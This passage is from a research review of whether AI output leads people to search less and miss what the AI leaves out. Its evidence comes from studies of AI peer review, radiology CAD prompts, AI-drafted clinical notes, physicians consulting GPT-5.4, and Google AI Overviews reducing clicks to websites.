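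| Compared with one human reviewer's criticisms | Same part of the paper | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

A single AI reviewer raised about as many of a human reviewer's criticisms as a second human reviewer did, even though the researchers limited each AI review to five points and human reviews averaged nearly nine. Twenty-six percent of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged about 82 percent of those to be correct. AI reviewers were good at checking statistics and reading the papers' computer code, which human reviewers often skip. The AI reviewers were worse at knowing what is normal in a field, and sometimes complained that a paper lacked something it contained.

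A person who read one of these AI reviews and stopped there would leave out nearly three quarters of the criticisms they would otherwise have made. The same would happen with a colleague's review, so the loss does not depend on the AI being a poor reviewer. Even together, the three AI reviewers missed about 41 percent of the human criticisms that the scientists rated correct, significant and well supported.

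The loss could be smaller if people keep searching but focus on the parts the AI commented on, as the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. In one comparison, 64 percent of a person's criticisms were about parts of the paper that an AI reviewer also commented on, though the AI often made a different criticism. Someone who focused on those parts but still judged them independently could still make many of their own points. They would be most likely to miss the other 36 percent, which were about parts the AI had not mentioned.

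Reviewers in a large trial also thought that people and AI notice different things. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI conference that added one labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. In a voluntary survey, 49.4 percent of responding reviewers and senior committee members agreed that the AI review had missed points a person would probably have caught, and 14.0 percent disagreed. Almost as many, 46.6 percent, agreed that it had found problems a person would have had difficulty catching.

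Only 13.8 percent of respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. We can't tell from this whether respondents searched less, because people may not notice what they stopped looking for, and there was no comparison group of papers without an AI review.

Adding more AI reviewers would not restore the variety lost when people stop searching. In the study by Kim and colleagues, about 21 percent of pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3 percent of pairs from different human reviewers. Human reviewers who all start from the same AI list could also lose some of their variety, much as the developers who had GPT-4's comments together covered fewer different lines of code.

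## Do clinicians catch what an AI system leaves out?

Radiologists worked with partial lists long before chatbots existed. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on a medical image that may be abnormal, but each program usually detects only a few kinds of abnormality. One designed to detect lung nodules on a chest X-ray won't mark even an obvious broken rib. The radiologist gets the first finding without effort but may still have others to look for. This is closer to the contract owner's position than reading an X-ray with two abnormalities without CAD.

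### Nodule prompts and the rest of the image

A prompt that helps find a nodule might free a radiologist to look harder at everything else. In 2007, Berbaum and Caldwell tested whether prompts would counteract satisfaction of search on chest X-rays (*Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*). They included prompts that always marked the nodule and never a harmless spot, which is more accurate than real software can be.

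With these prompts, nodules still made readers worse at detecting other abnormalities, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly from that in earlier experiments without prompts (p = 0.52). This weakens the argument that people who are given one finding will have more attention left to look for others.

Readers with prompts also seemed more reluctant to report the other abnormalities than readers in the earlier experiments, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Berbaum and Caldwell suggest that these readers may have searched less. Or they may have searched as much as before but wanted stronger evidence for anything the software had not marked. The reluctance may also have been unrelated to the prompts, since radiologists in later chest X-ray studies showed the same reluctance without any CAD.

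More encouragingly, *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues, 2013) found that CAD prompts for nodules made readers faster and more accurate at finding nodules without making them less accurate at detecting other abnormalities. Its three experiments used 51 chest CT scans and covered the detection of several types of abnormality, the effect of the prompts, and a task in which readers looked only for nodules.

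The experiments used only 51 scans, so they could have missed a small loss of accuracy. Even if accuracy didn't change, radiologists could have reported fewer abnormalities on CT, as they did in the 2015 chest X-ray experiment, where accuracy held steady but they reported fewer of the other abnormalities.

The type of image may matter too. A CT reader has to scroll through slices to reach the next nodule prompt and sees the rest of the chest on the way, while an X-ray is a single image, so its reader can go straight to the mark.

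### What a missing mark means

Those experiments concern abnormalities that the software was not built to find. Missing something it was built to find is different, because the absence of a mark is then evidence, though not proof, that nothing is there.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 brain scans show an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of a blood vessel. The software marks 90 of those 100 scans and falsely marks 90 of the 900 healthy ones. That leaves 820 unmarked scans, 10 of which show an aneurysm. The chance of an aneurysm is about 1.2 percent in an unmarked scan, compared with 10 percent across all scans, so it is sensible for a radiologist to spend less time on the unmarked ones, even though they include every aneurysm the software missed.

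A missing mark carries no information about an abnormality outside the software's scope, so radiologists need to know that scope and look for such abnormalities as carefully as ever. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* lists findings in emergency department patients that its software was not trained to detect, including an enlarged heart, overinflated lungs, a hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) and a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs). It also cites research that examined bone fractures and collapsed areas of lung as findings outside a program's targets. A radiologist who forgets one of these limits could take a missing mark as reassurance about something the software never checked.

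Radiologists can also overestimate how reliably a program finds what it was designed to detect. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports comments from people who read scans of the brain's blood vessels with AI help. They overwhelmingly agreed that finding every aneurysm mattered far more than avoiding false alarms. Many assumed that a commercial product must have been designed with that priority, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might miss.

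The readers thought their job was to sort out the false alarms, which tests the AI's precision but reveals little about its recall. They also said that it was hard, for legal reasons, not to follow up on something the AI had marked. A radiologist who dismisses a mark may have to explain that decision later, but there is no record of a warning if nobody marked the aneurysm. These comments help explain why readers might search less, but they don't show that any reader missed an aneurysm for this reason.

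### Changing a correct answer

A missing mark can also lead a physician to abandon a correct finding. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* compared physicians' readings before and after they saw the output of a commercial CAD program. The software helped physicians detect lung cancers overall, but in one case a physician correctly identified a cancer and then changed to a wrong answer after seeing that the software had not marked it.

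The physician had already found the cancer, so neither early stopping nor a lapse of attention can explain the error. The physician must have given too much weight to the missing mark. In the contract example, the owner would underline the renewal clause, see that the AI's list does not include it, and then erase the underlining.

Studies that ask physicians for a reading before showing them the AI's output can detect such changes of mind, but not whether the output affects how physicians search. The physicians have already done their own search before seeing what the software marked. To detect a narrower search, a study has to show some physicians the output from the start.

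### When the AI marks the wrong nodule

*Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* reports two studies of CT readers, one in the United States and one in Japan. Readers judged that the AI had marked the most concerning nodule in 89 percent of the American cancer cases and 75 percent of the Japanese ones, and that it had missed it in the rest. In 4 percent of the American cases, the AI missed that nodule but marked other findings of concern, so readers had a correct but partial list.

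The readers caught some of the AI's omissions, since they reported them. But the percentages depend on what the readers noticed, so they may make the AI look better than it was. A reader who failed to notice an unmarked cancer would have had no reason to say that the AI had missed the most concerning nodule.

In one case, readers were suspicious of a scan that the AI had rated negative. The scan showed small, faint nodules, which the study counted as harmless because nobody had diagnosed cancer within two years. When radiologists looked again, the nodules appeared to be a very early form of cancer that doctors were managing by watchful waiting. The study therefore counted the readers as wrong even though they may have been right to disagree with the AI.

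With AI help, the readers in Japan were 14 seconds faster per case on average, and their confidence increased. Neither result shows whether they found fewer of the nodules that the AI missed. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* gives a hypothetical example of this kind of error in breast imaging, in which a radiologist confirms the lesion that an AI flagged, stops searching and misses suspicious spots in the other breast.

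### What an overall score can hide

Many reader studies report one accuracy figure for all abnormalities, whether or not the AI marked them. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes an experiment by Lemke and colleagues in which radiologists read chest X-rays faster with AI help but no more accurately. The radiologists could have missed more of the abnormalities the AI left unmarked and made up for it by catching more of the ones it marked.

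Here is an invented example with 100 abnormalities, of which the AI marks 80.

| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80 marked abnormalities | 76 | 80 |
| 20 unmarked abnormalities | 14 | 10 |
| All 100 | 90 | 90 |

The total stays at 90 even though detection of the unmarked abnormalities falls from 70 to 50 percent. Radiologists gain less from the AI the better they already are at finding what it marks, so a smaller drop in detection of unmarked abnormalities is enough to cancel the gain. Lemke and colleagues raised automation bias as a concern, but an overall result can't confirm or rule out this pattern.

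Hospital records have a related limitation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 148 radiologists who received AI notifications about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. It reports how often radiologists diagnosed an embolism when the AI had predicted none. In each such case, the radiologist went beyond the AI's output.

The rate does not show how many emboli the radiologists missed. If they diagnosed an embolism in 1 percent of the scans that the AI rated negative, they might have found every embolism in those scans, or only half if 2 percent of the scans had one. To find out which, researchers need a diagnosis that doesn't depend on the original radiologist's report.

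Eye tracking could show how CAD marks change the way radiologists search an image. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a pilot study with chest X-rays, found that displaying the marks affected reading time, the length of the path the eyes took and how much of the lungs they covered. Coverage matters most because it could separate abnormalities that radiologists never looked at from ones they saw and dismissed. But the older eye-tracking studies found that radiologists often miss abnormalities they have looked at directly, so normal coverage would not prove that the marks did no harm.

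### Drafted messages and notes

Doctors who review AI-written text need to compare the draft with what they know about the patient from the record or the conversation, and notice what is missing.

The main evidence is an experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians caught planted omissions in AI-drafted messages about as often as planted factual errors, though they missed most of both. The similar rates suggest that people are not especially prone to missing omissions. AI judges do catch fewer omissions than errors, so *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* treats this gap as a feature of machine review.

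The comparison is limited because some planted errors are easier to see than others, and an important missing warning may stand out more than a slightly wrong date. The result also can't show that the draft caused physicians to miss the omissions. To test that, researchers would need to have other physicians write replies to the same patients from scratch, then count how many replies included the missing facts.

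Detection rates in other studies were higher. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Bedi and colleagues found that clinicians with the source document beside them caught 50.4 percent of omissions. In another study it cites, twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8 percent of missing words that were evident from the surrounding text, with individual rates ranging from 42 to 92 percent. A note that omits an allergy can read perfectly well, without the visible gap a missing word leaves in a sentence.

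Clinicians may also see a gap and decide that it doesn't matter. In a five-country study by Bergman and colleagues, clinicians found errors of any kind in 6.2 percent of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 percent of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the automated reviewer may have been too strict. In other work by Bergman, ten clinicians agreed only modestly about whether an automated reviewer's warnings were genuine. A low error count from human reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they were inattentive, unless researchers know in advance what is missing.

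Biro (2025) also studied notes written by AI scribes and concluded that errors in these notes need to be evaluated to reduce risks to patients. The study did not address how many of these errors a physician would notice before signing.

Editing records give only a rough idea of whether clinicians catch omissions. In the pilot study where physicians reviewed their own AI-drafted notes, they left 15 percent of notes unedited and changed a median of 9 percent of the words. An unedited note may have needed no changes, or the physician may have missed an omission.

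### Good advice that doctors left out

Doctors can also leave out things the AI mentioned. Wu and colleagues, whose benchmark of medical cases showed that most of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, also ran a randomized study with 101 US physicians. Most worked in internal medicine, family medicine or emergency medicine. The cases were questions that such doctors would normally send to a specialist.

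Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions. In one condition, they could search the internet and use medical references but not AI. In another, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and in the third, they could use any resource, including commercial medical AI tools. The researchers scored all 606 plans against the specialists' ratings, using a measure that combines precision and recall and gives more weight to serious errors.

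Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The difference was larger when the researchers compared plans where the physician had used AI with plans where the physician hadn't, but that comparison is less reliable because physicians chose when to use it. They may have used it more for some kinds of cases, or those who used it may have differed in skill from those who didn't.

Even with AI help, physicians scored below leading AI models working alone. Transcripts of 222 cases in which 72 of the physicians consulted GPT-5.4 help explain why. These physicians sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. They often left out appropriate actions that the AI had suggested, though they also added appropriate actions that it had not. If they had kept their own plans and added everything GPT-5.4 recommended, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4 did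 in those conversations.

This is a different failure from displacement, because these physicians had the recommendation on the screen. The formula for the change in recall assumed that people keep every issue the AI names. If they keep only a share k, the formula becomes:

change in recall = r(k − f) − (1 − r)(u − v)

In the contract example, the owner found 6.2 problems unaided and 7 with the AI's list. If the owner acts on only 80 percent of the six problems on the list, the total with the list falls to 5.8. The owner then loses 1.2 problems by not acting on listed ones and 1 through displacement. Making people search harder would recover only the loss from displacement.

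A shorter plan did not necessarily mean worse care. Physicians may have left out a recommendation because they disagreed with it, or because it seemed too obvious to write down, such as a follow-up visit. The automatic grader was also strict about actions that a plan only implied, although the instructions had asked for complete plans. And because the scores did not include financial cost, they favored adding one more test.

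At least some physicians added actions that weren't on the AI's list, but this doesn't show whether they added fewer than they would have thought of alone. The study has much of the data needed to check, because about two physicians handled each case under each condition. Researchers could compare how often the actions that GPT-5.4 fails to suggest appear in plans written with and without it. They would first need to settle on a single list of GPT-5.4's suggestions for each case, because its suggestions in the study depended partly on what the physician asked.

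### When the right diagnosis is not on the list

An AI-written list of possible diagnoses that omits the right one is like the fault tree with missing branches. A doctor has to think of the missing diagnosis without a reminder, and may divide their confidence among those listed.

When a patient has only one illness and the AI's list leaves it out, every diagnosis on the list is wrong for that patient. A doctor who chooses one has both accepted a wrong suggestion and missed the right answer. In the contract list, by contrast, all six named problems are real. Researchers could better isolate the effect of an omission by using a patient with two illnesses, such as pneumonia and a blood clot. The AI would name only the pneumonia, and researchers would compare how often doctors find the clot with and without the list.

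In at least part of such a trial, doctors should also see the list before they settle on their own answer. Otherwise the trial would mainly measure whether they abandon a diagnosis, as the physician did with the lung cancer.

### Which studies measure displacement?

To measure displacement, a study must compare how often people find the same omitted items with and without AI help. Two clinical experiments come close to this, and their results differ. Schartz and colleagues found that nodule prompts did not impair the detection of other abnormalities on CT scans. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, when the software missed an error and gave a false alert instead, medical students did worse than they did without alerts.

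The lung cancer study compared the same physicians on the same images before and after CAD, so it measured only whether they changed their minds. Berbaum and Caldwell compared readers who had prompts with readers in earlier experiments, so other differences between the experiments could have affected the result. The planted-error experiment and the published results from Wu and colleagues don't include an unaided comparison for the specific items the AI left out.

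Different expectations of what the software covered may explain part of the difference between the CT and prescribing results. A nodule detector gives no reason to think the rest of the chest is healthy, but a student could reasonably expect prescribing software to flag a dangerous prescription. The false alerts may also have mattered, and prescribing is a very different task from reading a scan. Researchers could test the role of expectations by showing two groups of radiologists the same marks on the same images and telling only one group which abnormalities the software looks for.

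## Do people visit fewer sources after an AI answer?

Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, on some search results pages. Readers have to open other pages to find out what the summary leaves out, whereas a radiologist using AI can look beyond its marks to the rest of the image. Researchers can't easily tell what readers have missed, but they can count how often people open a website after seeing the summary. Marketers call a search in which the user opens none of the results a zero-click search.

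Many searches ended without a click before AI summaries existed, because people often find a phone number or a date on the results page. People also ask different things in the searches that produce an AI summary. A fair test therefore has to compare similar searches with and without one.

### Hiding the overview

Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested this in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google as their main search engine. The participants installed a Chrome extension that recorded their searches and clicks on their computers for two weeks.

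The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. For 396 people, the extension changed nothing. For 374, it removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. The other 295 got AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, whenever they searched.

The extension recorded each overview it removed, so the researchers could compare the first two groups on just the searches for which Google supplied an overview, about 42 percent of searches. The table shows the April 2026 draft's results for clicks to outside websites, excluding clicks on advertisements.

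| Searches | Measure | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google supplied an overview | Clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google supplied an overview | Searches with no click | 72% | 54% |
| Google supplied no overview | Clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Google supplied no overview | Searches with no click | 50% | 47% |

The last two rows are a check on the method. They cover searches where there was nothing for the extension to hide, so the groups should have behaved alike, and the small differences between them could easily be chance. In both groups, more than 95 percent of people said they had noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure, so awareness of the study's purpose probably doesn't explain the extra clicks.

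In their revised paper of June 2026, Agarwal and Sen report a slightly larger effect, with an overview cutting clicks by 39.8 percent and making zero-click searches 34.5 percent more common. The second figure is a relative increase, as the share of searches with no click rose from 54 to 73 percent, or 19 percentage points, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

The effect across all searches is smaller, because most searches had no overview. In the April draft, people made 0.52 outside clicks per search with overviews and 0.64 without them, a drop of about 19 percent. The researchers swapped the two groups after two weeks. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, they told Seufert that the results after the swap were consistent with those from the first period.

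The participants were fairly active web users who had signed up for paid research, and the extension did not cover their phones. Other people might click more or less often.

### Which visits disappeared?

Google's AI Overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80 percent of them. In those searches, people averaged 0.32 clicks with the overview and 0.60 without it. When the overview was further down, they averaged 0.68 clicks with it and 0.69 without it. Google chose the positions and may have put overviews lower for different kinds of questions, so moving an overview down might not restore the lost visits.

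The first ordinary result lost the most visits. People clicked it 0.12 times per search when an overview appeared at the top, compared with 0.23 times when the extension hid the overview. The second and third results lost fewer visits, so the overview mostly replaced a visit to one prominent page. Even without the overview, people opened fewer than one outside page per search on average, so few of them can have been comparing several sources.

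PPC Land reports that hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks per search when people were looking for information. The researchers detected no effect when people wanted a particular website or to buy something, but they had fewer of those searches to analyze.

An overview reduced clicks by about 0.28 per search among participants who were comfortable using AI tools, compared with 0.15 among the rest. The reduction was also larger among people over 37. Whether people said they trusted AI-generated information made no significant difference.

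Google has argued that clicks from pages with overviews are "higher quality", meaning that people who do click are more interested in what they find. If overviews mainly removed brief, pointless visits, the visits that remained should have been longer on average. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything on the page, or how long they stayed. The lost visits therefore seem to have been much like the ones that remained, although time on a page is an imprecise measure of reading.

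### Equally satisfied

In a survey at the end of the study, people with and without overviews reported almost identical satisfaction with Google, information quality and ease of finding information, averaging about 4 out of 5 on each. Agarwal told Seufert that an overview at the top catches people's attention and answers their question, but that people are equally happy visiting websites when it isn't there. He acknowledged that people might have forgotten a small gain in convenience by the time they took the survey.

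These ratings are poor evidence about omissions. A person who never learns that a summary left out a drug interaction has no reason to rate it lower, just as people given half the arguments felt well informed in the experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues. The unchanged ratings show that people did not miss the overviews, or the websites they would otherwise have visited, but one group could still have learned more than the other.

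### AI Mode and a second experiment

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, fewer than either of the other groups. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, even if it included several questions. Those who stayed to the end of the study rated Google about one point lower on each of the three five-point scales.

But many people left this group early, either by removing the extension or by installing tools that took them back to ordinary search results. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode more than those who left, so the average opinion of it may be even lower than the ratings suggest. The dropouts also make the click figure less reliable, and Agarwal and Sen treat all their AI Mode results as exploratory.

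Wang, Gleason, Bart, Wilson and Metaxa published a similar randomized experiment with 1,100 people in August 2026. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, reports that removing both overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches with an outside click by 8.8 percentage points. This is close to the result of Agarwal and Sen's experiment, where hiding overviews raised that share by about 10 points across all searches.

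When Wang and colleagues gave people only AI Mode, the share fell by 18.8 percentage points, with fewer clicks to news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia. People had fewer search sessions but spent longer on each one. They trusted the information less, and some complained that they saw fewer or less varied sources and had trouble reaching particular websites. They also used other search engines, such as Bing and DuckDuckGo, more (up 11.2 percentage points), so some of the visits missing from Google may have started there.

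These complaints suggest that at least some people notice when a search tool narrows what they see. The narrowing may be harder to notice with an AI Overview because the ordinary links are still below it.

### Earlier browsing records

Before these experiments, the best-known evidence came from the Pew Research Center, which published its first results in July 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. In March 2025, 900 US adults let the researchers record their browsing. The participants made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18 percent of which produced an AI overview.

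| What people did next | Page with an overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

When a page had an AI overview, people clicked a source cited in it on only about 1 percent of visits. The other differences remained after the researchers adjusted for query length and wording and for each person's habits.

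The Pew researchers do not claim that overviews caused these differences. A person who asks how long to boil an egg may be both more likely to get an overview and less likely to need a website. The researchers also collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so some people may have seen a different page. Google said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The later experiments deal with the differences between queries and still find fewer clicks.

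The rise in ended sessions resembles the early stopping that Hollingworth and colleagues saw after people found a clear face. But a session counted as ended if the person left the browser for just five seconds, and people may leave because they have found what they needed.

### Visits to Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) looks at the same change from the website's side. Google made overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 and began doing so in the European Union only in 2025. The paper compares visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with those to the German versions, before and after May 2024, and then repeats the comparison with the French versions.

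Visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German articles and 4.82 percent relative to the French, which is about 100 million fewer visits a month. These figures come from the October 2026 version. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) still cites an earlier estimate of about 15 percent.

Wikipedia's 5 percent drop is compatible with the experiment's drop of about 40 percent because the experiment's figure covers only searches with an overview, while Wikipedia's averages over every search that led there, including those from countries and search engines without overviews. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if all the lost visits were American, they would amount to about 13 percent of American visits.

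The estimate assumes that, without AI answers, English, German and French traffic would have changed in the same proportion. Their traffic had already diverged slightly before May 2024. The researchers calculate that the result holds as long as later divergence was no more than 40 percent of the largest earlier change for German, or 35 percent for French.

Wikipedia is also one of the sources AI summaries cite most often, but any visits that came through those citations were too few to make up for the loss.

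### People who start using chatbots

People choose to use a chatbot, whereas an overview appears whether or not they want one. Padilla, Lam, Lambrecht and Hollenbeck followed 2,041 people who began using ChatGPT or a rival in 2022 and 2023, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. For about 20 weeks, their search engine use did not measurably change compared with people who had not yet started using a chatbot. Then their searches fell by 21.7 percent.

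The researchers interpret the delay as a learning period, in which people found out which questions a chatbot handled well before they stopped double-checking its answers with a web search. Searches with question words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, while searches for a particular website held steady. This fits the interpretation, but browsing records don't show why people searched. They may have rarely double-checked answers even at first, and just taken 20 weeks to form a new habit.

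Visits to the 500 largest websites did not fall significantly, but traffic to millions of small ones fell by 41.8 percent. Small websites may cover rare problems or unusual views that a general answer leaves out, though nobody examined the content of the pages people stopped visiting.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses newer data, recorded on US desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025, when ChatGPT was gaining the ability to search the web. People went on to an outside website in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. About three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in those ten months.

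ChatGPT sessions and Google queries are not equivalent, since people also use ChatGPT to write letters or fix code, and it answers many requests without searching the web. Shi and colleagues could not read the conversations, so they used the other websites a household visited within 15 minutes as a rough guide to the task. The gap between ChatGPT and Google hardly changed when they compared similar contexts. People followed links most often during programming or academic research, in about 13 percent of sessions, but rarely while browsing reference sites.

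Shi and colleagues also tracked 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly. Their weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose by about 9 in the first four weeks, from an average of 35. By weeks 20 to 30, they had fallen by about 14, or 39 percent of the original average. ChatGPT's answers may have caused the early rise by prompting people to look things up. Or people may have started using ChatGPT when they had more to find out, for instance at the start of a job search, and searched less once the need had passed.

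To avoid this problem, the researchers used a date that households did not choose. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI let people use ChatGPT's web search without an account. Households that already used ChatGPT this way began using it more, compared with households that used Google's Gemini. The researchers detected no overall change in their use of conventional search engines. But among households that had searched relatively little before, conventional searches fell by 3.7 a week, or about 36 percent.

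### When AI answers lead to more browsing

Zhang and colleagues cite work by Gholami and colleagues in which people who took up chatbots visited a larger number of different websites, although other studies find that AI reduces browsing. Shi and colleagues report that Gholami's group also found a short-lived rise in searching and suggested that chatbots can complement search engines. A chatbot can give people a new term to look up or introduce a product they had not considered.

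This does not necessarily conflict with the later fall in searches. Shi and colleagues saw both a rise and a fall in the same households at different times. A person can also visit more websites in total while making fewer visits to each.

Zhang and colleagues found that overviews increased activity on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities. Google's policies exclude sexually explicit communities from overviews but not from ordinary search results, so the researchers used them as a comparison group. After Google extended overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0 percent relative to the explicit ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4 percent.

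The increase was more than twice as large in communities where people share opinions and experiences as in those where they mostly share facts. The researchers' explanation is that you can get the capital of France from an overview, but to learn what living in Paris is like, you still want to read what residents have written, which the overview helps you find.

Much of this advantage disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode, where people can ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page. The study measured comments rather than visits or reading, and explicit communities may have followed a different trend for other reasons. Still, it is good evidence that an AI answer can lead people to a source when they can see the summary isn't enough.

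Google says that overviews help people find useful websites and encourage them to search more. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, wrote in August 2025 that the total volume of clicks was "relatively stable" and that claims of decline rested on "flawed methodologies", according to UCLA Anderson Review.

Total clicks could hold steady while clicks per search fall, if people search more often or more people use Google. Agarwal and Sen found no sign that overviews made people search more, but their estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with anything from about 12 fewer searches per person over two weeks to 22 more, on an average of 98. The effect on clicks is clearer. Among people who stayed in the study for the full two weeks, those shown overviews made about 16 outside clicks from searches where Google supplied one, and those not shown them made between 23 and 24. So even if total clicks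 from Google have not fallen, the people shown overviews visited fewer websites than they would have without them.

### What a missing click can mean

In the experiment's June figures, 54 of every 100 searches that trigger a Google overview ended without an outside click when the overview was hidden. In most of these, the person probably never intended to open a website, or found what they needed in the short extracts under the links. When the overview was shown, 73 ended without an outside click, so the overview accounts for a net 19.

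In some of those 19 searches, the overview met the person's need. Researchers call this good abandonment, and it saves time without harm if the answer is right and complete enough for the purpose. In others, which look the same in click records, the person may have skipped a check they would have been wise to make. For example, someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may have meant to read a pharmacist's page but stopped after a reassuring summary.

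Records can also miss visits. Shi and colleagues note that a session with no recorded visit may mean the person got a satisfactory answer, abandoned the task, or reached a website in a way the data did not capture. People can also look something up later on another device.

The drop from 0.61 to 0.38 clicks shows that people read fewer sources, but not that they do less independent checking than they used to. When a search has no overview, the first page a person opens is usually where they get their answer, and there is no AI answer to check. When there is an overview, opening a website can be a way to check it.

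A more direct measure is how often people opened an outside page, which they did in 27 of every 100 searches with an overview. At most, then, about 27 in 100 of these searches could have included a check on a website opened from that search, and some of those people will have clicked for other reasons, such as to buy something. People may also have checked by reading the extracts or searching again. To separate checking from other reasons for clicking, researchers need experiments in which they know what people are trying to find out.

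Opening a source that an AI overview cites is a good way to check its claims, but a page the overview did not use may be more likely to contain what it left out. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside overviews received only about 8 percent of clicks, so most visits came from links elsewhere. This could help people find omissions, but an ordinary result may also be one of the cited pages, and where a link appears is little indication of whether the page adds anything.

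None of these studies measured whether the AI answer was incomplete. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit by Hu and colleagues of searches about baby care and pregnancy, which found overviews on 84 percent of results pages. Those overviews often lacked medical safeguards or warnings. But the browsing studies did not record which readers needed a missing warning or whether the page they would have opened contained it.

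Clicks can't measure what readers lose by not opening a page, because that depends on what the page would have added to the AI overview. Suppose there are ten important facts about a drug and the overview gives six. If the first ordinary result gives only five of those six, a reader who skips it loses nothing and learns one more fact than the page alone would have taught them. If the page gives seven facts, including two that the overview leaves out, a reader who stops at the overview knows six, compared with seven from the page alone or eight from both.

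## Do people check AI answers less in experiments, and are their decisions worse?

Browsing records show how many pages people open after an AI answer, but not whether opening more would have improved their decisions. To find out, researchers have to give people questions with known answers and record what they look up.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model, was right on three questions, chosen at random, and wrong on the other three. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognize themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.

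Participants could send the chatbot more messages, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

### Who checked and who didn't

| Source | Never used it | Did not use it on a given question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary websites | 32% | 44–46% |
| Other AI tools, including AI search summaries | 59% | 75–82% |
| Further messages to the chatbot | 60% | 76–79% |
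| Any of these | 13% | 27–31% |

Eighty-two people opened an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 did so for none, so almost three quarters of participants did the same thing every time. But when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong, and only 33 said they always checked.

People were not detectably more or less likely to check the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. The best predictor of checking was how much they trusted chatbots in general. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot making mistakes.

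Participants opened at least one page on more than 60 percent of questions. In the field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, people opened an outside page in only about 27 percent of Google searches with an AI Overview. The laboratory figure is probably higher than it would be in everyday use, because participants earned a small bonus for accuracy, had a search button in front of them, and knew that the extension was recording their visits. Many others dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

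Everyone in this experiment had the chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have looked at more sources without one.

### Did checking help?

People who more often consulted other AI tools gave more right answers, but the number of ordinary websites they opened had no measurable relation to their accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that asking a second AI tool could be a good way to check the first one's answer.

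Their more detailed results give this advice less support. When individuals opened more AI pages for a question than they usually did, they were no more accurate on it, so the people who consult several AI tools may just be better at this kind of question. When the researchers analyzed right and wrong chatbot answers separately, the link with accuracy was significant only for the right ones. Using a second AI tool may have reassured people who already had the right answer without helping those who had a wrong one.

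The choice of questions may also explain why ordinary web pages didn't help. The researchers had planned to use questions that chatbots had failed, but newer models answered most of those correctly. They wrote five of the six questions themselves, choosing topics on which sources conflict. For the chatbot's wrong answer, they picked the most common misleading answer in the search results, so someone who looked the question up could easily find a page with the same mistake.

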